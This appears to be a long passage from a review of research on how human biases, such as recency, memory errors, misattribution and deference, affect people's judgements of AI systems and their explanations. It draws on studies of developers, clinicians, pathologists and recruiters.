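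Smith and colleagues call the greater weight given to later replies a possible recency bias, but those replies may deserve it. A chatbot's first reply is often just a greeting, while the sixth can show whether it has repeated or contradicted itself. The chatbots were small by current standards, and nobody changed the order of the replies. Rearranging a conversation would usually make it incoherent, so recency is much harder to test in conversations than in robot videos.

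### When the first impression wins

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found a primacy effect, the opposite of recency. In their experiment, 110 students used an AI system to search cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four of the rules involved things the system recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Some students started with the system's strengths and others with its weaknesses.

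Participants who saw the weaknesses first later underestimated how accurately the system detected the things it was good at. A recency effect would have led them to overestimate that accuracy, because they had just finished four rules on which the system did well. They also made fewer mistakes about the rules than the other group, who seem to have relied on the system too much after a good start.

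About half of the students also saw explanations, which showed the segments of video behind each result and how confident the system was about what it had detected. The explanations did not remove the effect of order or help students predict what the system would find in new images. Students got about 60% of these predictions right with or without explanations (guessing would give 50%), but those who had seen explanations were more confident.

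Other studies have mixed results on whether early or late events matter more. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment in which severe robot errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end. Nourani and colleagues cite one in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while the effect of later errors was temporary. In another of their own experiments, people who knew the subject kept their low trust after a bad start, whereas novices adjusted theirs as they saw more. Luebbers and colleagues describe a study of imaginary hotel stays in which bad events mattered more at the end and good ones at the beginning.

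One possible explanation is that first impressions matter more when people can act on them. The people watching the robot saw all six videos whatever they thought of it, but the students could decide how much to rely on the system. A student who distrusted it might pay less attention to its later successes. The evidence for this is mixed. Students who saw the system's weaknesses first reported using the explanations less, but they made as many searches as the others.

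Confirmation bias predicts that first impressions will last, because people who misread evidence against their first view never give a system that starts badly full credit for improving. The peak-end rule predicts that a good ending will make up for much of a bad start. If both biases are at work, their effects are opposite and may have cancelled out in an experiment that finds no effect of order.

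The timing of the question may also affect which effect is stronger. Smith and colleagues cite older psychology experiments in which recency was stronger when people gave their verdict immediately, while the last item was still fresh. But recency can persist after a short delay, as it did after the memory game in the robot experiment.

### From failed tasks to poor explanations

Almost all of this evidence is about how well a system performs. No experiment seems to have varied the order of good and bad explanations while keeping the system's answers the same, so applying the peak-end rule to explanations is an inference.

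In the closest result, students who saw the cooking system's weaknesses first said they used its explanations less (F = 4.76, p < 0.05). This is a measure of use, not of how good students thought the explanations were. The result is also less certain than it looks, because only 54 students saw explanations and the statistical test treated each student's ratings of three kinds of explanation as if they came from three different people.

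The order of errors could matter less for explanations. Anyone can see that a robot has failed to pick up a table leg, but a misleading explanation may go unnoticed, in which case it cannot become a memorable peak. Spillner and colleagues found that many people barely read explanations, so they might not remember individual ones well enough for the best or worst to stand out.

People might also rate explanations poorly because they remember the wrong answers that came with them. The officer who calls the explanations useless may be thinking of the week when the system refused three good customers. The order of errors would then affect ratings of the explanations, but only by changing the officer's view of the system's accuracy.

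Researchers could easily run a direct test of order effects. They could show everyone ten correct answers, eight with clear explanations and two with absurd ones, and place the absurd ones first, in the middle or last depending on the group. Because all the answers are correct, the system's accuracy could not explain a difference between the groups' final ratings. Some participants should rate each explanation as they go and others only at the end, in case frequent ratings change what people remember.

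### Rating each case as it comes

Luebbers and colleagues recommend collecting ratings during use and averaging them, because the averages of their own ratings taken between videos hardly changed with the order. An average gives every case the same weight, wherever it came in the series. They also suggest avoiding sessions that end on an unusual failure, and leaving more time between major events.

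But rating each video did not prevent memory errors. Everyone in the robot experiment rated all six videos, and those who saw the failures last still gave a low overall score a few minutes later. An organisation that collects ratings during use therefore needs to base its verdict on those ratings rather than on the final impression.

Stepwise ratings reduced order effects more in a sports study that Luebbers and colleagues cite than in the robot experiment. People watched an ultimate Frisbee player demonstrate skills in ascending or descending order of ability. Those who judged the player only at the end gave extra weight to what they saw first, but order had no detectable effect when people judged after each skill. Although this was a primacy effect and the robot experiment found a recency effect, judging each part separately reduced the order effect in both.

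The robot experiment asked participants to rate the video they had just watched, which measures something different from asking "How much do you trust the system now?" Suppose a system gets nine cases out of ten right, and a perfectly rational user answers the second question after each case by reporting the share it has got right so far. If the error comes first, the reports rise from 0% to 50%, 67% and eventually 90%, and they average 71%. If the error comes last, the reports are 100% nine times and then 90%, and they average 99%. Averaging these reports would create a strong first-impression effect even though the user has no bias.

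Ratings made during use have their own biases. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people look at pictures and later pick them out from similar ones. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose a picture, saw a computer's suggestion, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the computer on a sliding scale.

Trust fell more after a wrong suggestion than it rose after a right one. A wrong suggestion also lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, although the suggestion was just as bad when the participant ignored it and answered correctly. Right suggestions raised trust more when the participant's own first choice had been wrong. The ratings therefore partly measured how well the participant had done. Similarly, a loan officer could give a sound explanation a low rating because the borrower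 later defaulted.

Case-by-case ratings can also miss faults that appear only across many cases. "Existing debts" may look like a reasonable explanation for one applicant, and an officer who rates each explanation separately may not object when the next fifty applicants get the same one. An officer who gives an overall verdict is more likely to take the repetition into account.

The chatbot study found some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues expected one chatbot to do best and compared it with three others on three qualities. In all nine comparisons, ratings of the whole conversation favoured the expected winner more often than ratings of individual replies did. However, whole-conversation ratings varied more when the researchers repeated the analysis on different batches of data.

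One option is to ask raters to score both each reply and the whole conversation, though Luebbers and colleagues warn that frequent questions can bore or tire them. By taking a suitably weighted average of the two scores, Smith and colleagues could tell the chatbots apart with slightly less work from raters than with whole-conversation ratings alone, and far less than with reply-by-reply ratings alone.

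Rewording the final question might also improve it. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared 1,889 people's reports of their well-being during everyday life with their later summaries of the same period. The peak and the end influenced the summaries disproportionately, but the effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined the peak and end as single moments, days or weeks. Nobody seems to have tested different wordings with AI explanations. A manager could, for example, replace "Are the explanations good?" with "In how many of this week's cases did the explanation help you?"

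## Comparisons of what people remember with what was recorded

Researchers can use records to check whether people correctly remember how long a task took or who wrote a sentence. When people rate a robot or a week of explanations from memory, researchers can compare those ratings only with other opinions, such as the ratings the same people gave along the way.

Few studies of AI users include both people's memories and a record of the same events. The best known is about speed rather than explanations, but its final question is similar to asking how much the AI helped, as many organisations do after trying out a system.

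### Sixteen developers and their time logs

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

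The developers logged their working time on each of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. In an exit survey, they estimated how much faster or slower AI had made them. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

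The developers thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but the measured effect was a 19% slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. If the remembered saving was exactly 20%, the gap between memory and measurement could be anywhere from 22 to 59 percentage points.

The recorded times were also self-reported, since the developers logged them. But the developers also recorded their screens for many tasks, and the slowdown for those tasks was 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings and 24% when calculated from the logged times. The developers therefore seem to have reported reliably on individual tasks but misjudged the overall effect of AI.

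### A task that nobody did

A developer estimating how much time AI saved on a task can remember how long the task took with AI, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

Suppose a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. A developer who remembers the 119 minutes correctly but thinks the task would have taken 149 without AI will report a saving of 20%. So will a developer who correctly estimates 100 minutes without AI but remembers spending only 80 with it. Developers gave only an overall ratio in the exit survey, so their answers don't show whether they misremembered the time they spent or misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI.

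The error seems more likely to come from imagination than from memory. The developers' estimate afterwards was close to their forecast, which they had made before there was anything to remember. They also knew a good deal about their tasks, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without). AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the biggest savings, so they had some idea of which tasks suited AI, but they overestimated how much it would help overall.

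*Confirmation bias in AI experimentation*, a set of slides (Wierda, 2026), describes a PhD student who used a language model to fit and plot some data and had working code after ten minutes. The student thought the task would have taken 30 minutes without the model, while Wierda, who was watching, thought it would have taken five at most. Wierda calls both reactions confirmation bias. Even a perfect log would show only the ten minutes, so it could not settle their disagreement about how long the task would have taken without the model.

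Memory may still have affected the developers' estimates in the METR trial. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and time spent on easy work might seem shorter in retrospect. Each developer had also done about seven tasks without AI, which they could have used for comparison. But the tasks were so few and varied so much in length that one person's log would have been a poor guide to AI's effect, and the slowdown became clear only when the researchers combined everyone's logs.

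The result also resembles confirmation bias, since the developers kept their belief in AI despite experience that contradicted it. But they may never have noticed the contradiction, because they couldn't tell from any single task how long it would have taken the other way. A better exit survey would ask people how many minutes they remember spending on each task and, separately, how many they think it would have taken without AI. Researchers could then check the first answer against the log.

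### Newer tools and weaker records

The trial's AI tools are long out of date, and the trial has become difficult to repeat. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the data from it an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without AI.

The second experiment covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and that the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both estimates are compatible with no effect. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want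 to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take twenty hours without AI and two with it. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger.

The time records also became less reliable, because developers who used AI agents often did something unrelated while an agent worked, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken them. This is a problem for research that compares memories with records, since the records need to be trustworthy.

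The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI shortened tasks by 6% overall and by 12% where developers had expected a substantial saving. If that difference is real, developers could again tell which tasks suited AI.

People now report much larger gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but nobody timed the respondents' work. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that has collected both survey answers and experimental measurements from the same people on the same question.

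The survey offers some hints about how people arrive at such figures. METR designed two questions about the value of people's work to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably, as they might if people were forming their estimates on the spot. METR also examined the public work of two respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they had learned from the 2025 result or overcorrected for it.

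METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot measured the gain from using one model instead of the other, so its results cannot be used to check anyone's belief about how they would have done without AI.

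Logs can also record changes that people don't report. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote and deleted much more code, and switched contexts more often. In a separate survey, 62 developers who had used AI reported that they had become more productive but that little else had changed. Because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, the mismatch does not show that any individual misremembered. The respondents may also have failed to notice such changes rather than forgotten them.

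### Whose idea was it?

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested memory more directly in *The AI Memory Gap* by asking people which of their ideas had come from an AI. The 184 participants thought of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination.

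About six days later, the participants took a surprise memory test. They saw their own 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said which they remembered working on. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers.

| How they had worked | Recognised the item | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
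|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 97% | 38% | 79% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 88% | 79% | 89% |

People seldom forgot that they had worked on something, but they often forgot where it came from. When they had written a sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they usually claimed the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than if they had guessed at random. They still rated their certainty at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were hardly more certain when they were right than when they were wrong.

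Some of these errors may come from guesswork. The test showed the sentences but not the original short ideas, and 58% of participants mentioned using clues such as writing style. A person who recognised a sentence as their own might have assumed that the idea was theirs too. If everyone had given the same answer to both questions, they would have been right about whose idea it was only about 20% of the time in the two mixed cases. They did better, so they must have remembered something.

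Zindulka and colleagues recommend using AI either throughout a piece of work or not at all when people will have to rely on memory. The shortcut of assuming that an idea and its wording came from the same source weakens the case for this, because it gives the right answer whenever they did, even if people don't remember. They also recommend keeping a log of what the AI contributed, and the case for that doesn't depend on why people make the mistake.

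A loan officer who restates the system's reason for a refusal in their own words in the case notes is doing much the same thing as the people who wrote sentences about the chatbot's ideas. A month later, the officer may remember the reason as their own and treat the system's reason as independent support for it, which would count one piece of evidence twice. But the experiment was about brainstorming, and people may remember the source of an explanation better when they have to decide whether to trust it.

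### Remembering what never happened

The participants also said they remembered working on 27% of the new sentences, though no chatbot had encouraged these false memories. The figure was 39% for new sentences about problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had made these distinctive by including invented names.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some then answered questions from a chatbot built on a language model, and others answered a survey. Five of the questions were misleading. People questioned by the chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who took the survey, and more than three times as many as a control group. A week later, the number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen.

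The researchers set out to mislead people, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can distort people's memories rather than how often ordinary chatbots do so. The result is still a reason to record a reviewer's account of a case before the reviewer discusses the case with an AI system.

### Understanding that shrinks when someone tests it

People can also remember an explanation correctly but misjudge how much they understood, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked.

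Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training. Forty people took part in sessions with a researcher, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. Participants used SHAP values for individual cases to try to work out how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

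People were revising a judgement about what they understood, not misreporting a past event, so this is not recall bias. The fall in their ratings is weaker evidence of poor understanding than a wrong answer would be, because hard questions can discourage people who understand a system fairly well. Researchers therefore need to score the answers as well as collect the ratings.

### What logs, notes and restatement can detect

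Suppose that after a month with the new system, the loan officer rates the statement "The explanations helped me understand how the system decides" six out of seven. The same score could come from an officer who has forgotten most of the charts and is judging by the few they remember, one who credits the charts with something learned from a colleague, or one who remembers the charts and their source correctly but cannot say what the system would do with the next applicant.

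Different checks detect different errors. In a restatement test, listed in the table below, people explain in their own words how the system reaches its decisions.

| Error | Saved log of what the AI showed | Notes written at the time | Restatement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting what the AI showed | Yes, if people also say what they remember | Only for what they wrote down | Partly, since people may never have understood it |
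| Misattributing the source | Yes, for anything the AI supplied | Only if the notes name the source | No |
| Overrating one's understanding | No | Partly, if the notes include reasons | Yes |
| Misjudging how one would have done without AI | No | No | No |

Detecting the last error requires a comparison with people or tasks randomly assigned to go without AI. METR is finding this comparison harder to make.

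A restatement test given straight after an officer reads a chart shows whether they understood the explanation, and a second test a month later shows whether they still remember it. The test should also include a new applicant, because an officer can repeat "high debts lower the score" without knowing whether debts would outweigh a long work history. Even a perfect restatement shows only that the officer understood the explanation, which may misdescribe the system.

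## Simulated casework with doctors, recruiters and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or crowd workers who knew little about the task. Professionals know more, so they should catch more of an AI system's mistakes. They also hold firmer opinions, which may make them quicker to dismiss advice they disagree with, as the more confident property experts in Bauer's study seemed to do.

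Researchers usually study professionals with vignettes, which are realistic cases on paper or on a screen.

### Pathologists counting tumour cells

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Pathologists make such estimates routinely, because some molecular tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, but they often disagree.

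The experts judged 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen, next to the system's examples of a typical tumour cell and a typical healthy one. The estimates came from a real system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made many errors on the rest.

The researchers looked for "false confirmation", in which an AI system repeats a person's mistake and the person sticks to it. They selected 216 cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. In these cases, each extra point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's was associated with an extra 0.61 points between the AI's estimate and the expert's final one. Experts therefore tended to finish closer to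 the AI's estimate when they had started closer to it.

That pattern can arise without any bias. Suppose an expert always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate. If the expert starts at 40% and the AI's estimate is 50%, the expert's final estimate is 6.1 points from the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 70%, the final gap is 18.3 points.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and added a second test. They estimated how much weight the experts gave to each number, separately for AI estimates close to the expert's own and further from it. A weight of 0.60 on the AI means that, for the same first estimate, the final estimate was 0.60 points higher for each extra point in the AI's estimate. An expert who deferred to the AI to the same degree however far apart the estimates were would have the same weights in both rows of the table. Standard errors are in brackets.

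| AI's estimate | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.17) |
| More than 15 points away | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.06) |

The researchers conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias. The weights differ in the direction they predicted, but they report no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. It easily could be, because the gap in the weight on the AI is 0.17 and its standard error is about 0.18 if the two sets of cases are independent. The first row is probably so imprecise because it is hard to tell which estimate the expert followed when the two are close together.

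The two rows also contain different kinds of case. The researchers required all the errors to be in the same direction for the close estimates but not for the distant ones. They also left out every case in which the final answer was about right, so an expert who rejected nearby bad advice and corrected the mistake would not appear in the table.

The experts may also have been right to discount AI estimates far from their own, because the system was often badly wrong. They reported more confidence when the AI's estimate was close to their first one (3.87 out of 5, against 3.24), but the images in those cases may have looked clearer.

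### What a ten-second timer changed

The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still answer after the countdown ended. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse. The figure from their first test, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it, and they suggest that time pressure weakened the bias.

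The fall is only about 1.4 standard errors. Greater deference to the AI would also produce it, since an expert who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI gives 0.65, and one who always moves 44% of the way gives 0.56. The researchers designed their second test to separate the two explanations, but they did not repeat it for timed and untimed images.

Rosbach and colleagues have better evidence that the timer increased deference. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the experts averaged 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it (p = 0.005). They think automation bias may take over from confirmation bias when people are in a hurry.

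Research on time pressure without AI gives mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which it made criminal investigators rely more on their existing beliefs and increased confirmation bias in legal judgements, and one in which it had no significant effect on software testers. Time pressure could well affect investigators and pathologists differently, because a hurried investigator can rely only on their own first impression, while a hurried pathologist also has the AI's number. Pressure in a working laboratory also differs from a countdown on each specimen, because it comes from a backlog.

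### History: heat-maps that gave the fault away

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when an AI system is reasoning badly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail.

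Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI system's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat-maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows their accuracy with it.

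| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat-map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased models, the heat-maps raised clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval -2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased predictions.

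The heat-maps did reveal the fault. In one case, the model had highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation communicates as well as the explanation itself. A doctor might, for instance, think the shading shows where the disease is rather than what the model relied on.

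These results measure deference rather than confirmation bias. The clinicians saw the prediction in the six AI cases before giving an opinion, so nobody knows whether those who accepted a false diagnosis of pneumonia had already suspected it.

Doctors may also have noticed bad advice without using the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could change the doses.

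The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks went to the recommended dose. Each explanation got about 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to confirm. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they had looked at them.

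### Recruiters and lenders with preferences of their own

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Germany and Italy would correct a discriminatory AI system. Most of the team work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had solved timed addition problems and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more problems correctly, and bankers earned more if the person they lent to had repaid more. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score.

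One group chose alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both systems used LIME to show plus and minus signs for each characteristic. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

Even so, the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who chose alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, the professionals favoured men.

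Neither system had much influence. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following every recommendation. In a summary for the Commission, EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. But because the professionals so often ignored the generic system, their choices were probably less biased against women than the system's would have been.

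Before choosing, the professionals said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who stated a preference acted on it to the same extent with the fair system, the generic system and no AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. This can happen without confirmation bias. Suppose one recruiter would choose the man in 60% of mixed pairs and another in 40%, and a system that favours men raises both rates by five percentage points. The first recruiter then agrees with the system 65% of the time and the second 45%, although it influenced them equally. Under confirmation bias, the system would have influenced the first recruiter more, and the experiment found no sign of that.

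The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer may therefore accept a reason because it suits the organisation, whatever they privately believe. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this is, but asking reviewers for their personal opinions would miss some of what influences their decisions.

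### Radiologists who count the same X-ray twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared professionals with the Bayesian standard more directly. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, and some read the same cases both with and without an AI system's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average it did not improve their diagnoses.

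The researchers described the radiologists' final beliefs with a formula:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

For a perfect Bayesian, both powers would be 1. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a radiologist who is 80% sure of a disease should become 92% sure after seeing evidence that is three times as likely if the disease is present than if it is absent. If that evidence comes from the AI, the formula predicts that the radiologist will be only 82% sure. If the AI's evidence is equally strong in the other direction, the radiologist should drop to 57%, but the formula predicts a drop to only 72%.

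The formula gives the AI the same low weight whether it agrees or disagrees with the radiologist, so it describes a general reluctance to use the AI rather than confirmation bias, even though a radiologist who stays at 72% looks like someone protecting a belief. In practice, people may respond differently to agreement and disagreement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found that a formula of this kind predicted lay people's beliefs less well than rules under which people change their beliefs more when the AI contradicts a firm opinion.

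The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI system that reacts to the same shadow adds little new evidence. This helps to explain why the AI made diagnoses worse when its prediction was uncertain. A probability of 30% is high for a disease that few patients have, so on its own it counts as evidence of disease. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists became more suspicious on average, whereas a Bayesian who allowed for the overlap would have become less suspicious.

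### Does experience help?

Experience seems to protect somewhat against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

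Inexperienced people can also be worse at accepting good advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced doctors most often followed the AI when it was wrong, and most often kept their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

Experts do not always do better, though. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors looking for a condition of the gullet disregarded correct AI advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after good advice, and more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had just agreed with. Neither confirmation bias nor deference would lead someone to abandon a diagnosis the AI supports. Some of these changes may just be doctors judging the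 same image differently on a second look.

In the chest X-ray experiment, neither radiologists' experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which people who judged their own accuracy more realistically benefited more.

It is less clear whether experience changes confirmation bias itself. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis, then trusted an AI recommendation more if it matched their own. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the psychologists who rated their own expertise highest were the most sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion. As with the property experts, this scepticism could be bias or reasonable doubt, since a real expert's first opinion is more often right.

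Most of this work is medical. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten and colleagues (2023) in which front-line public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Similar experiments with judges or intelligence analysts seem to be rare.

### What each design can detect

Few studies of professionals combine a recorded first opinion and a known right answer with realistic working conditions.

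| Task | Opinion before the AI's advice | Right answer | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Recorded two weeks earlier | Expert-checked labels on the cells | Real images, no patient history |
| Breathing failure | Recorded only for other cases | Known diagnoses | Real cases on a screen |
| Intensive-care doses | Recorded just before | No single right dose | Mannequin and simulated ward |
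| Hiring and lending | General preferences only | Applicants' actual results | Invented jobs and loans |
| Chest X-rays | Recorded for some participants | Average view of five specialists | Past cases, familiar kind of software |

Researchers can compare judgements most cleanly by recording an opinion just before showing the AI's answer, but judging first can itself change how people respond to the advice. Leaving some weeks between the two judgements makes this less likely. But a pathologist who said 40% the first time might say 50% two weeks later even without advice, and the researchers would attribute that change to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used both approaches and a third in which nobody saw a case twice, and the AI's average effect on accuracy was similar in all three.

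The answers treated as correct are also less certain than they look, because five specialists can make the same mistake. A radiologist who spotted it would then be marked wrong.

Hardly any of these designs separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer, but *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one that does. Clinicians choose an insulin dose on their own, again after seeing the AI's dose, and a third time after seeing its reasons. In ten cases the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer made medical sense. If clinicians find shuffled reasons as reassuring as real ones when the AI's dose matches their own, they are probably judging the reasons by whether they agree with the dose.

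### From a vignette to a rate of harm

In a vignette study, the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, it was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced readers' accuracy by about 60 percentage points. That would mean about 18 extra errors per 100 mammograms. If the AI were wrong 3% of the time and readers reacted the same way, there would be about two. But readers might become less watchful when errors are rare, or learn over months which suggestions to doubt.

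An error in a vignette also may not be one that would harm a patient in practice. If a molecular test needs at least 20% tumour cells, a pathologist who estimates 55% when the truth is 45% does not affect the result, but one who estimates 25% when the truth is 15% may cause a false negative. In a hospital, a colleague or a further test might catch that mistake, but vignettes usually leave out both.

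Counts of false confirmation need similar care. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of repeated ear infections. When the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, hardly any doctors changed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. But these doctors were already wrong, so the AI did harm only if they would otherwise have looked again and found the mistake, which cannot be inferred from a count of errors.

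Records from real practice cover real cases but usually lack the professionals' first opinions and the right answers. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews data on 102,059 online consultations in which doctors could see an AI system's list of possible diagnoses. The doctors chose a diagnosis from the list 84.2% of the time. This could mean that the AI was good, that the doctors deferred to it or that both reached the same conclusion separately.

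*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed hospital radiologists after an AI system began flagging blood clots in the lungs. Disagreement seems to have fallen and then risen again among the radiologists who disagreed with the system most. The paper suggests that they may have deferred too much at first and later become more independent. An afternoon-long vignette study would miss such a change, but it is impossible to tell from the records whether the later disagreements were correct.

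Following up the patients would not fully solve this. Agarwal and colleagues point out that many chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they suspect of having the condition. If a doctor and an AI system both wrongly clear a patient, the hospital may never do the test that would show they were wrong.

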